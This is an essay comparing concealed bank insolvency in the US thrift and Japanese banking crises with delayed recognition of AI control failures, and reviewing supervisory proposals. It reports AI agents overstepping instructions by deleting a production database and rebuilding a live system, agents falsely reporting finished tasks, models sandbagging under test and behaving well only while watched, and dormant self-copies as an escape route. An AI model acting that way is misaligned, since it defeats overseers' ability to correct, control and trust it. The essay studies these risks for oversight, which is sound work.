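# Concealed bank insolvency as a model for delayed recognition of AI control failures, and its limits

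## How insolvent banks stayed open, and what an AI control failure is

A bank is insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth. Hundreds of American savings banks were insolvent during the 1980s, as were many Japanese banks during the 1990s, and a good number of them kept taking deposits and making loans for years before anyone in authority admitted it. Some people expect failures of control over artificial intelligence (AI) systems to follow the same pattern. A developer would lose control of a system, and the signs would be visible, but nobody with the power to act would treat it as a failure until an outside event forced them to. Judging this comparison requires distinguishing between the senses in which a bank can be insolvent. It also requires defining loss of control, for which the AI literature has no agreed definition.

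### Two tests of a bank

A bank's assets are mostly the loans it has made, and its liabilities are mostly the deposits it owes to savers. Its assets minus its liabilities are its net worth, or capital, which belongs to the owners. A bank with $100m of loans and $95m of deposits has $5m of capital, so it can lose $5m before it owes more than it has.

That sum depends on what the loans are worth, which can be measured in two ways. Book value is the figure in the accounts, which for a loan is usually the amount the borrower still owes. Market value is what a buyer would pay for the loan today. The two are about equal when the bank lends the money, but they diverge if the borrower's prospects change, as happened in Japan, or if interest rates change, as happened in the United States. A bank is balance-sheet insolvent when it owes more than its assets are worth, whether or not its accounts show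 it.

A firm passes the cash-flow test, by contrast, as long as it can pay its debts as they fall due. An ordinary company whose liabilities far exceed its assets tends to fail this test before long, because its suppliers and lenders learn of the trouble and stop giving credit. A bank's lenders are its depositors, and without some guarantee they would withdraw their money too.

Deposit insurance removes depositors' reason to run, because a public fund promises to repay them, up to a limit, if the bank cannot. The American institutions in question were thrifts, or savings and loan associations, which used insured deposits to make long-term mortgage loans. Their insurer was the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC). In 1980 Congress raised the insurance limit from $40,000 to $100,000 per account. *The Savings and Loan Crisis and Its Relationship to Banking* (1997), a history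 by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insured commercial banks, lists this increase among the factors that raised the eventual cost of the crisis. A saver below the limit doesn't need to check whether a thrift is sound, and may well prefer an unsound one that pays slightly more interest. An insured bank can therefore be insolvent for a long time without missing a payment.

### A worked example

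Suppose a thrift holds $100m of loans and owes $95m in deposits. The loans pay 6% a year and have ten years left. To keep the sums simple, the borrowers pay only interest until they repay the full $100m at the end.

Market interest rates now rise to 12%. Nobody will pay $100m for loans that bring in $6m a year when the same money in new loans would bring in $12m. The price a buyer would pay is the value today, discounted at 12%, of everything the loans will yield:

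6/1.12 + 6/1.12² + … + 6/1.12¹⁰ + 100/1.12¹⁰ ≈ 33.9 + 32.2 ≈ $66m

The deposits are still $95m. Net worth is $5m on the books but actually about −$29m. No borrower has missed a payment, and perhaps none ever will.

Rates on deposits rise as well, say to 10%. The thrift now owes its savers $9.5m a year in interest and takes in $6m, so it loses $3.5m a year (leaving out salaries and rent). It does not have to find that money anywhere. Most savers leave their interest in the account, where it simply becomes a larger balance, and new deposits cover whatever the others withdraw. The debt grows, and so does the interest on it:

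| $ millions | Loans at market value | Deposits | Net worth on the books | Net worth at market value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day rates rise | 66.1 | 95.0 | +5.0 | −28.9 |
| One year later | 68.0 | 98.5 | +1.5 | −30.5 |
| Two years later | 70.2 | 102.4 | −2.4 | −32.2 |

This thrift is insolvent at market value from the first day. It becomes insolvent on its own books during the second year. It passes the cash-flow test for as long as savers leave their money there.

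There is some reason to wait in this position. If rates fell back to 6% after one year, the loans would be worth $100m again and the thrift would survive with $1.5m of capital. If rates fell back after two years, the thrift would still be $2.4m short. Leaving it open is a bet that interest rates will fall, and the amount at risk grows every year.

### The thrifts and the Japanese banks

Something close to this happened to the whole American thrift industry when interest rates rose sharply between 1979 and 1982. Thrifts lost $4.6bn in 1981 and $4.1bn in 1982. By the FDIC's count, 415 of the 3,287 insured thrifts were insolvent at the end of 1982 even at book value, excluding goodwill and other intangible assets. A national commission later estimated that closing them in early 1983 would have cost about $25bn, roughly four times what the insurer had. The government instead lowered capital requirements,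 loosened the accounting rules and let thrifts into riskier lending. Rates fell and many thrifts recovered, but others grew quickly and lost heavily on commercial property. The number of insolvent thrifts still open reached 705 in 1985. The clean-up began only in 1989, when the insurer itself was already insolvent. Curry and Shibut (2000), in *The Cost of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, put the final cost of 1,043 thrift failures at $152.9bn, of which taxpayers bore $123.8bn.

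Japan's banks got into trouble because borrowers could not repay. Share prices fell by nearly 40% in the year after December 1989, property prices then fell too, and property companies stopped servicing their loans. According to Nelson and Tanaka (2014), in *Dealing with a banking crisis*, the Ministry of Finance counted on an economic recovery to repair the banks, until a string of failures in November 1997. In 1998 a new supervisor inspected the major banks and found two of them insolvent, though both had received public capital that March. The state nationalised them. More inspections followed, and Fujii and Kawai (2010), in *Lessons from Japan's Banking Crisis, 1991–2005*, stress the regulatory pressure that made banks dispose of bad assets in 2002. In 2003 accountants refused to certify the accounts of Resona, a large banking group, which then needed public capital. In *The financial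 crisis in Japan during the 1990s*, Nakaso (2001), who had led the Bank of Japan's crisis team, puts the cost up to March 2000 alone at ¥86 trillion, or 17% of GDP.

Six years' delay does not account for the whole sixfold difference between the American figures of $25bn and $152.9bn. The commission's estimate assumed that the insolvent thrifts owed 10% more than their tangible assets, and much of the later loss came from property loans that thrifts had not yet made in 1983. But delay did contribute, because thrifts that were already insolvent stayed open and made some of those loans with insured money.

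Supervisors in both countries chose to leave institutions open when the rules or the institutions' true condition called for closing them. Bankers and economists call this forbearance. Japanese banks did much the same for their own customers, lending failing companies the money to keep up their payments, or cutting the interest, so that the loans did not count as failed. This is usually called evergreening or zombie lending.

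*Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap, 2008) gives the arithmetic behind the practice. A bank that classified a loan as "at risk" usually had to set aside 70% of its value against losses. If it restructured the loan on easier terms, it had to set aside 15% at most. On a loan of ¥1bn the difference is ¥550m, which a bank close to its minimum capital might not have had. To estimate how common the practice was, the paper calculates the interest each listed company would have paid on the best terms available to any borrower, then identifies the companies that paid less. In the early 2000s about 30% of the companies did, though they held only about 15% of the assets. The method misses new loans made at normal rates so that borrowers could pay off old ones, so the practice may have been more common than these figures suggest.

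### What counts as an AI control failure

An AI control failure is a state in which an AI system acts against its developer's or overseer's intent and the means to prevent, detect or stop it do not work. If a system tries something forbidden and a monitor catches and halts it, control has worked. A useless monitor is a weakness, but not yet a control failure if the system acts as intended. In a roughly similar way, a bad loan does not make a bank insolvent if the bank has enough capital to absorb the loss.

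The definition also describes a state, which may last for some time before it does any damage. This makes insolvency a tempting comparison, because an insolvent bank can still pay every customer who asks for their money on a given day. A plane crash or a chemical spill, by contrast, is over when people hear of it.

Most of the literature uses the term "loss of control", but definitions set very different thresholds for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it is "extremely costly or impossible". The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower threshold, which is met when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic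 General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets a similarly low threshold, met when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) criticizes much of this work for never defining control, which makes it hard to say what someone has lost.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, show that whether an incident counts as loss of control can depend on the definition used. Their example is a coding system that wiped a company's production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This could count as loss of control under the European definition but not under the safety report's, because people regained control easily. They worry that without an agreed threshold, officials will either raise false alarms or miss early warnings. Competing definitions could also delay recognition, because anyone who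 would rather not acknowledge a failure can pick the definition that excludes it.

Their own answer is to speak of degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though possible, perhaps at great cost.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, and human extinction is their example.

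To set the boundaries between degrees, Stix and colleagues went through 130 works, found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one official definition, and kept the 12 that were concrete enough for a dollar estimate. They put the line between the first two degrees at about $1.4bn of economic damage, a figure they took from a US government threshold for a national-level cyberattack and adjusted for inflation. The degrees are useful, but the scale is meant to measure both severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt), and Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for both. The scale therefore has no place for the AI failure that would most resemble a hidden insolvency, one that has caused no economic damage so far but is already very hard to reverse.

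Small failures have already happened. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes one at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. A coding agent, an AI system that carries out programming tasks through a series of its own actions, was given a routine bug to fix. It decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage. In the terms above, this was probably a deviation. The evidence for the more serious degrees of failure is indirect. In June 2026, Bollinger and colleagues knew of no confirmed incident on which they could test their methods for detecting systems outside human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, reports evidence that AI systems sometimes use limited abilities to undermine control, but no evidence that current systems could cause a full loss of control. Unlike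 the thrift crisis, which is documented in audited accounts, a severe AI control failure is still a forecast as far as anyone knows, though one could have happened and stayed hidden.

Researchers also distinguish active loss of control, in which a system circumvents or opposes oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions because they trust the system or because competitors are doing it. Bollinger and colleagues treat an intermediate case as the nearer danger. In this case, an institution properly deploys an agent that goes beyond what its operators intended, while they check its work less and less because it has been useful. This does not require AI more capable than what exists now, and it is hard to identify the day on which the institution lost control.

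The last term is the point of no return, the time after which a bad outcome can no longer be prevented, even if nothing visible has happened yet. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, divides catastrophic cases into those where regaining control is extremely costly and those where it is impossible. The point of no return is when a case moves from the first group to the second. He suggests this could happen quietly if a hostile system left dormant copies of itself on scattered devices, even after people had contained it. It might also happen if a society depended on AI for so long that it lost the skills to do without it, or could no longer agree to switch it off. He notes that the outcome need not be extinction, but it would stay fixed indefinitely.

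Nothing in the thrift crisis corresponds to this. The government could have closed the insolvent thrifts in 1983 or 1986, and did close them after 1989, at a financial cost each time. Late recognition is expensive for a bank supervisor, but an AI overseer could recognize a failure too late to do anything about it.

### Seeing a failure and acting on it

Detection occurs when someone sees a sign of the failure. Recognition occurs when a person with authority treats it as a failure and acts. The recognition lag is the time from the first observed sign to recognition.

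The thrifts' insolvency was easy to detect, because interest rates were public, thrifts held mostly fixed-rate mortgages, and anyone who could do the calculation in the worked example could see roughly where the industry stood. Many officials accepted the figures but denied that they mattered, arguing that the losses were only "on paper" and would disappear when rates fell. Roger Mehle, an assistant secretary of the Treasury, argued that thrifts had no serious problem because their income arrived in cash, as mortgage payments, while most of their expense was interest credited to accounts and never withdrawn. He was right about the cash-flow test of solvency, but his argument did not address the balance-sheet test. Measured from the end of 1982, by which time 415 thrifts were insolvent on tangible book value, the recognition lag was a little over six years.

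Japan is a more mixed case. In October 1992 the Ministry of Finance published an estimate of ¥12 trillion in bad loans at the major banks. Nelson and Tanaka report that a confidential ministry paper put the figure for the whole system at ¥50 trillion by late that year, and that the Bank of Japan had privately told the ministry it was more than ¥40 trillion. Part of the gap arises because the published figure had narrower coverage, but senior officials plainly knew the problem was much larger than the public realised. They did not know its full extent, because inspectors were few, the ministry relied on what banks reported about themselves, and some banks were slow to grasp the state of their borrowers. When Hyogo Bank failed in 1995, its bad loans turned out to be 25 times what it had published a few months earlier. Officials continued to reassure the public after the forced inspections began.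 Caballero and colleagues quote a vice minister who said in February 1999 that the banks' problems would be over "within a matter of weeks", and they note that the supervisor was still calling the banks well capitalised in 2002.

Recognition of an AI control failure could break down at either stage. The failure may go unseen. Developers do most of their testing in laboratory conditions before release, and Bollinger and colleagues find a large gap between that testing and what anyone observes once a system is in use inside an institution, among old software and hurried operators. Unlike a mortgage, a system might also give plausible accounts of its work that conceal what it is doing.

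Someone may also see the failure without anyone acting on it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of real-world incidents from conversations with AI systems that users had posted publicly. People who read those conversations may detect a failure but have no authority over the system. Gruetzemacher puts a verification step between detection and response, and this is a likely place for a warning to stall. A strange transcript may come from a system working against its overseers or from a badly worded instruction, and it may take a lot of work to tell which.

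The recognition lag starts only when somebody observes a sign of failure, so any time a failure goes unnoticed is a separate, earlier delay. That earlier delay was close to zero for the thrifts, but nobody can say how long it would be for AI. The two delays also need different remedies. Better measurement would probably have led to few thrift closures in 1983, when the insurer could not afford them, and a rule that compels an overseer to act on known failures would not help with failures nobody has noticed.

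### The parts of the comparison

The table below matches the parts of a bank's concealed insolvency to their nearest AI counterparts, though some of the matches are loose. The developer corresponds to the bank's owner, since it gains if the system stays in use. The bank's accounts correspond most closely to a collection of test results, incident reports and risk reports (developers' published arguments about how much catastrophic risk their models pose). These have no common format. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) reviews evaluations of AI agents and reports that a third of them give the same code to an agent that stopped safely and an agent that went out of bounds, much as if a bank recorded repaid loans and defaults in one column.

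Two cells in the table are blank. No fund promises to cover the losses of everyone an AI control failure might hurt, so the people harmed would bear those losses themselves. AI companies also have no equivalent of depositors. Their customers can leave, but the companies don't owe them money that they can all demand back at once.

| Part | Thrift or bank | AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden loss | Gap between the book value and market value of its loans | A system acting against its developer's intent, with controls that do not work |
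| Accounts | Balance sheet in a standard form | Test results, incident reports and risk reports, in no common form |
| Owner | Shareholders, and the managers acting for them | The developer and its investors |
| Supervisor | Federal Home Loan Bank Board; Japan's Ministry of Finance until 1998 | Government testing bodies; embedded evaluators (outside assessors with access close to an employee's) |
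| Insurer | FSLIC; Japan's Deposit Insurance Corporation | — |
| Depositor | Savers with insured accounts | — |
| Closure | The authorities take over the bank and pay its depositors | Shutting down or withdrawing the system, if that is still possible |

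## The case that AI oversight will repeat the banks' delay

People who expect AI control failures to go unacknowledged don't need to claim that AI companies resemble savings banks in general. They need only claim that the thrift delay had causes unrelated to mortgages, and that the same causes are present in frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time. Hardly anyone has written the argument out in full, but it depends on four conditions:

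- Outsiders can't see the true state of the institution or system.
- Whoever reports on that state gains from a good report.
- Somebody has the power to act on bad news but no duty to.
- The harm grows while they wait.

If all four hold, waiting is the easiest choice on any given day, and each day's delay makes the eventual admission more embarrassing and expensive.

### Who keeps the accounts

The thrift industry's losses were easy to estimate, but an individual thrift's official accounts, which were the ones that counted in law, were much less informative. According to the FDIC history, enforcement actions rested on regulatory capital, which the thrifts' supervisor, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, had helped to inflate. A thrift that sold a mortgage at a loss could spread the loss over ten years and carry the remainder as an asset. It could also count a rise in the value of its offices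 toward that capital.

The rule on mergers was stranger, because it let a buyer report a profit from taking over an insolvent thrift. Suppose a thrift had $100,000 of deposits and a $100,000 mortgage whose market value had dropped to $80,000. A buyer that paid nothing for the thrift took on a $20,000 shortfall, which it recorded as an asset called goodwill. From July 1982 the buyer could write off goodwill over as long as 40 years, or $500 a year in this example. Meanwhile it booked the mortgage's return to $100,000 as income over about ten years, or $2,000 a year. The result was a paper profit of $1,500 a year for a decade. Goodwill across the industry rose from $7.9bn in June 1982 to $22bn at the end of 1983, which was two-thirds of all regulatory capital. At the end of 1984, 71 thrifts were insolvent under the Bank Board's rules, compared with 695 if intangible assets were excluded.

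Thrifts compiled these accounts themselves, and reporting healthy figures allowed them to stay open. Twelve regional Home Loan Banks, which the thrifts owned, supervised them day to day. Until 1987, examiners couldn't make a thrift set aside money for doubtful loans promptly, and supervisors often ignored the examiners' recommendations.

Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, argued that many AI developers disclosed too little about their safety measures, testing and governance for outsiders to verify their safety claims. The problem is worst for models that a company uses only internally, which are often its most capable. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, points out that most regulation applies once a company releases a product, so internal tools largely escape it. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) finds that when regulators do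 examine AI, they mostly do so after the fact, using information and analysis from the company they are regulating, which has a financial interest in what they conclude.

A developer might even pass on a false report in good faith. Mehta cites evidence that some models deliberately underperform when they recognise that they are being tested.

### Who has to act

Thrift supervisors had wide discretion. The Bank Board cut the minimum capital requirement from 5% of insured deposits to 4% in November 1980 and 3% in January 1982. A law passed later that year required only "adequate reserves" in a form that satisfied the insurer. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, counted 445 thrifts that fell below even the 3% minimum and received forbearance between December 1982 and September 1986 (*Thrift Industry*, 1987). The Bank Board also had few means to do otherwise,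 because until 1984 it generally had no more than five enforcement lawyers and so pursued only its strongest cases.

American officials have even fewer obligations to act on AI. Mehta proposes two existing agencies to receive and assess reports of dangerous findings, but concedes that neither has a mandate to demand such reports or enforce anything. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Say No?* that, as far as they can see, no leading developer has described who outside the company could stop anything. Companies can also relax their own rules. Early versions of the safety policy at Anthropic, a leading developer, included commitments to pause. Mehta says a 2026 rewrite replaced these with safety roadmaps and risk reports. This looks a little like the cuts to the capital requirement, except that Anthropic was changing a rule it had written itself.

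Officials with discretion don't always wait, however. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to disable a newly released model, Fable 5, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Both restrictions have since ended through informal negotiation, the legal publication Lawfare reports. No standing rule required officials to intervene, so the episode is evidence that they are unpredictable more than passive.

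Officials may hold back from regulating AI because they believe their country should first secure its lead in an AI race. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) criticises this belief, describing it as a bet that policymakers can "win first and tidy up later". The bet succeeds only if the lead lasts, safety rules would have slowed the country noticeably, and arriving first adds more security than hurried deployment takes away. The officials who left insolvent thrifts open made a simpler bet that interest rates would fall.

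### What waiting cost

Interest rates did fall after 1982, but waiting still seems to have cost taxpayers more than acting promptly would have. In *Capital Forbearance and Thrifts*, DeGennaro and Thomson (1992) studied the 952 thrifts that failed the capital rules at the end of 1979 and did not close or merge during 1980. They revalued each thrift's assets and liabilities at market rates and estimated that dealing with the insolvent ones in 1980 would have cost $8.36bn. By July 1992 the government had closed 361 of the 952 directly, at an estimated cost of $49.7bn. Discounted to 1980 at Treasury yields, that is $20.34bn, more than twice the estimated cost of acting promptly. This figure excludes losses at thrifts that had merged into others or that the government had yet to close.

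Forbearance did work for some thrifts. DeGennaro and Thomson cite a study of 222 thrifts that were insolvent under ordinary accounting rules at the end of 1982. By September 1986, 65 were solvent again, 80 were still insolvent, and 77 had merged, closed or needed assistance. They also acknowledge that Benston and Carhill, in another 1992 study, found that forbearance was not costly. I put more weight on DeGennaro and Thomson's own result, mainly because it includes the thrifts that recovered as well as those that failed, but the size of the loss is less certain than it appears from the two headline figures.

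The savings banks that the FDIC insured suffered from the same rise in interest rates and also received forbearance, but with better results. A national commission partly credited restrictions on their growth and less creative accounting. Delay was probably most harmful where insolvent institutions could expand.

This matters for AI because the growth could be much faster. Suppose a bank has a hidden loss of $100m that grows by 10% a year, and nobody acknowledges it for seven years. The loss grows to 1.1⁷ ≈ 1.95 times its original size. Now suppose the $100m is instead the exposure to a faulty AI system, meaning the value of everything the system could damage, and that it doubles every six months.

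| | Growth | Delay | Size at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's hidden loss | 10% a year | 7 years | $195m |
| AI exposure | Doubles every 6 months | 1 year | $400m |
| AI exposure | Doubles every 6 months | 2 years | $1,600m |

The AI exposure passes the bank's seven-year total in just under six months. It grows by about 12% a month, so one month of delay increases it by a larger percentage than a year of delay increases the bank's loss.

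The six-month figure is an assumption. Mehta puts the doubling time of AI capabilities at weeks to a few quarters, but exposure also depends on what a model can access. A mediocre model with access to thousands of companies' systems could endanger far more than a brilliant one in a sealed test environment. The bank's $195m is also already lost, whereas the $1,600m is what a faulty AI system could damage, and most of it might survive. Even so, the expectation that AI failures will come to light in one year instead of seven offers little reassurance.

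### Whether a ledger would have helped

Defenders of the comparison argue that it doesn't depend on AI companies having a balance sheet of risk, because thrifts had balance sheets and recognizing their insolvency still took years. They are responding to the objection that, without such a balance sheet, we can learn little about AI companies from the history of banks that hid their losses.

The evidence for this is fairly good. In 1985 the economist Edward Kane published an estimate that the hidden losses in the thrift insurance fund had exceeded $100bn as early as 1982. GAO's *Thrift Industry*, a public report released in September 1986, examined what it cost the insurer to delay action on insolvent thrifts. Congress didn't provide money for the clean-up until August 1989, although the people in charge had been able to read about the problem for years.

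Besides the hope that interest rates would fall and the shortage of money in the insurance fund, DeGennaro and Thomson point to regulators' need to consider their careers and political patrons as well as taxpayers. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* adds that as long as thrifts looked better than they were, the insurer didn't have to record its own losses, which protected its senior officials' reputations.

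None of these reasons depended on ignorance, and two of them could easily recur with AI. An official may want to avoid blame for a failure, or may hope that next year's safety research will fix this year's model. An AI parallel to the empty insurance fund is harder to find, because withdrawing an AI system doesn't require the government to repay depositors. Some of the banks' delay came from that shortage of money, so incentives and discretion don't explain all of it.

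The ledger was also more useful than this argument implies. Without it, nobody could have counted the insolvent thrifts, and critics would have had much less evidence against the officials who waited. Recognition is probably slower without even such a record.

### Banking tools for AI

Most writers on AI who turn to banking are looking for a remedy. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, recommends bank-style supervision, which combines powers to demand private information with discretion over how to respond. But thrift supervisors had too much discretion. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* makes a similar proposal and acknowledges that supervisors depend on companies to select and organise information, that discretion makes it easier for an industry to win supervisors over, and that there is no agreed measure of how safe a model is.

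Other proposals borrow particular tools from financial regulation. *Frontier AI lab misalignment risk* would make developers hold capital in proportion to the risk that their models pursue the wrong aims. Lawfare suggests an industry body under government supervision, modelled on the one that polices American securities dealers. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* would give every member company a seat on such a body's board. This arrangement is uncomfortably close to the thrifts' ownership of the Home Loan Banks, although the board would also have independent directors approved by a government agency.

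Mehta's proposal is the most detailed of these. "Macro-prudential" regulation targets risks that build up across a whole sector rather than within one firm. Mehta's model for it is Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis. The proposal covers systems that developers use internally and has two layers.

The first layer is a reporting chain meant to shorten the recognition lag. Anyone who finds a danger, whether a company tester, an outside researcher or a government evaluator, sends a standard report to a government clearing house. The clearing house passes it to a working group for that kind of danger, which already has a response plan.

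The second layer consists of buffers. A bank's buffer is capital, and riskier assets require more of it. An AI developer's buffer would be a set of precautions, such as extra testing, independent audits, tighter network isolation and slower deployment. Three measures would determine its size:

- *Effective Compute-at-Risk* multiplies the computing power used in training by a score for the model's autonomy and a score for its reach, each between 0 and 1. A completely isolated model would score zero, so Mehta sets a small minimum for very capable ones.
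- *Cumulative Red-Team Hours* adds up the time that experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave, weighted by their independence and access. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 1,000 hours from a fully independent team count as 1,000 if the team can examine the model's internals, but only 200 if it can do no more than send queries.
- The *Alignment Robustness Score* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the model behaves safely under hostile prompts and during long tasks.

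The buffer is larger when the first number is high or when the second or third is low. Requirements would also tighten across the sector when capabilities were advancing quickly, much as bank buffers rise during a credit boom.

Mehta says that each banking rule's function carries over to AI but its form has to change. Auditors can check that a bank's assets and liabilities balance, but AI capability has no equivalent check. Markets don't continuously reprice a developer's risk. AI cycles leave supervisors far less time for judgment than credit cycles do, and no central bank can come to the rescue once a misaligned system has spread. Developers would also have a reason to game the measures. Banks gamed their own risk models, so current rules set a floor on the models' results at 72.5% of the standard calculation.

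Mehta anticipates the criticism that these measures are estimates built on other estimates and could give false assurance. Mehta replies that pilot exercises would test and calibrate the measures, and describes the exercises but reports no results. The thrifts show how serious the criticism is. Regulatory capital was a precise official number, yet in 1984 about nine out of ten insolvent thrifts counted as solvent by that measure.

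### Two clocks

Rosenbacke and colleagues worry more about time. They propose that developers publish two numbers for every new generation of model. One is the time it takes to build, from the start of training until it is ready for release. The other is the time an independent team with full access needs to check it, in a review whose scope the team set beforehand.

People who expect AI oversight to repeat the banks' delay worry about what they call review debt, which builds up when a developer trains or deploys the next model before anyone has properly assessed the problems found in the last one. Suppose a developer finishes a model every four months, and its one review team needs six months for each. The first review ends six months after its model is ready, the second eight months after, and the third ten months after. By the time the team reports on the third model, the developer has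 finished the fifth. They don't claim that checking must be faster than building, or that control is lost when the two speeds are equal.

Each developer would therefore also publish a rule stating which checks it must complete before taking the next major step. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to manipulate the clocks by starting the first one late or declaring a review finished early, so they want an outside supervisor to run both clocks. They also warn that a long review can be a bad one. Their only evidence that such delays occur is a case in which engineers at OpenAI noticed unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026 and understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. At the growth rate calculated above, exposure would have risen by about 26% in those two months.

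Those who make this case draw both their model and their warnings from banking. The Swiss supervisor voiced concerns about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers over the bank, but never the strongest ones. The bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### From remedy to forecast

Someone can support all of these proposals without believing that AI control failures will stay hidden for years, because bank supervision might be worth copying simply for sometimes catching problems early. Neither Mehta nor Rosenbacke and colleagues infer from the banks' history that AI overseers will also delay. A 2024 column in West Hawaii Today, *We may face another 'too big to fail' scenario as AI labs go unchecked*, comes closer. It warns that AI developers could repeat the pattern of an American bank whose rapid growth impressed investors while regulators missed warning signs in its loan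 figures, but that bank is its only example.

Two banking crises are weak evidence for a forecast, particularly since people remember the thrifts and the Japanese banks *because* recognition came so late. A fairer test would also count the banks that met all four conditions but that supervisors closed promptly. If there were many, the conditions would explain much less than they seem to. The AI record is too short to settle the question, and so far it is mixed. There was a two-month lag inside OpenAI, but a government moved against Fable 5 soon after its release.

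## Two opposite objections to the comparison

People can reject the comparison with insolvent banks as too hopeful or too gloomy. It may be too hopeful because a bank's losses were in dollars, its bills eventually fell due and the government could pay them, and perhaps none of this is true of an AI system that has slipped out of control. It may be too gloomy because AI systems constantly fail in small ways that people can see and learn from. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a view of this second kind in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). Most of the writing on either side is about AI risk in general, but the arguments apply fairly directly to the bank comparison.

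### What ended the concealment at the banks

The concealment ended in both countries, partly because of some features of banking. Banks kept their accounts in money, so critics could add up the losses. Bank managers couldn't alter outside figures such as interest rates and property prices, and a missed payment would make a bank's trouble public whatever its accounts showed.

AI may have none of this. Nobody can subtract a model's failed safety tests from its passed ones and learn whether the remainder is enough. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) write in *Towards a science of AI agent reliability* that the industry lacks good tools for measuring how reliable AI agents are, and even a good definition of reliability. Reliability ought to be easier to measure than control, since it covers only whether an agent does its job and not whether anyone could stop it. Kapoor and Narayanan are the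 leading advocates of the "normal technology" view, so this concern isn't limited to pessimists.

An AI system that was beyond its overseers' control but caused no trouble would also pass something like the cash-flow test every day.

### Examining something that can respond

*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* (Karnofsky, 2022) starts with car safety. A manufacturer crashes some test cars and has drivers try others on quiet roads, and the results predict fairly well how the cars will do in traffic. If testing misses a fault, the worst case tends to be a handful of accidents and a recall. Karnofsky wishes AI safety worked like this and gives four reasons why a good test result might mislead.

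He names one of them after Lance Armstrong, the cyclist who won the Tour de France seven times in a row while many of his rivals failed drug tests. More than five years after his last win, investigators concluded that he had been doping throughout. If developers retrain a model that has been deceiving them and then find fewer deceptions, the model may have become more honest, or it may have become better at deceiving or at judging when it would be caught.

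Suppose a model deceives its users in 100 of 1,000 tasks, and the developer's checks catch 60 of these cases. After retraining, the checks catch 12. The developer cannot tell from this count alone whether deception became rarer or harder to detect. If the checks still catch 60% of cases, the model now deceives in only 20 tasks, and retraining removed four-fifths of the problem. If the model still deceives in 100 tasks, the checks now catch only 12% of cases, and retraining made the deception harder to detect without reducing it.

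A mortgage can't produce this ambiguity, because its value depends on interest rates and the borrower and doesn't change when an examiner opens the file.

Karnofsky's "King Lear problem" is that an AI system might behave well for as long as people can retrain it or shut it down, and differently when they can't. Lear's two elder daughters flatter him while he is dividing his kingdom and turn on him once they have it. Volkswagen did something similar when it programmed engines to switch on their emissions controls only during laboratory tests. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the cheating software operated. An equivalent of the road test would be unsafe for AI, because it would mean giving a system a real opportunity to take control and seeing whether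 it did. Working out how an AI system might cheat would require understanding its internal workings, which researchers mostly couldn't do when Karnofsky wrote.

His other two problems concern systems more capable than those of 2022. The first is that models at that time were mostly too weak to deceive their supervisors in the ways that worried him, so he compared studying them to testing human medicine on lab mice. He correctly expected this problem to be temporary, and by 2025 even Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that leading models showed some deception. The second is that methods that work on today's systems might stop working on far more capable ones without anyone noticing, which he compared to first contact with extraterrestrials.

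Some of the later support for Karnofsky comes from people who disagree with him about catastrophe. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) sets out what Narayanan and Kapoor believe in common with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They all expect that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, meaning that the systems will not behave as people want and expect, and that evaluations will often fail to detect it.

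Unlike a loan, an AI agent also reports on its own work. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, file storage and unrestricted access to a command line. For two weeks, twenty researchers made requests of the agents or tried to make them fail. The researchers counted ten vulnerabilities and six cases of safe behaviour. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. These false reports may not have been deliberate, and Shapira and colleagues could identify them because they could check the computer. An overseer who relied on the agents' own reports would have recorded fewer failures than occurred.

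Even a model's written reasoning is open to dispute as evidence. OpenAI looked for signs of plotting in the reasoning its agents wrote as they worked. Cal Newport (2026), in *Are We at War with AI Agent "Civilizations"?*, objects that models sometimes write plausible reasoning that has little to do with how they reached an answer. He is arguing against alarm, but his objection also applies to reasoning that shows no signs of plotting.

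Defenders of the bank comparison have a good answer to much of this. Supervisors had to outwit bankers rather than loans, and the bankers knew when they were being examined. Japanese banks, for instance, used evergreening to make bad loans look good to inspectors. Examiners could nevertheless check a loan without relying on the banker, by visiting the borrower, valuing the property or looking up the interest rate.

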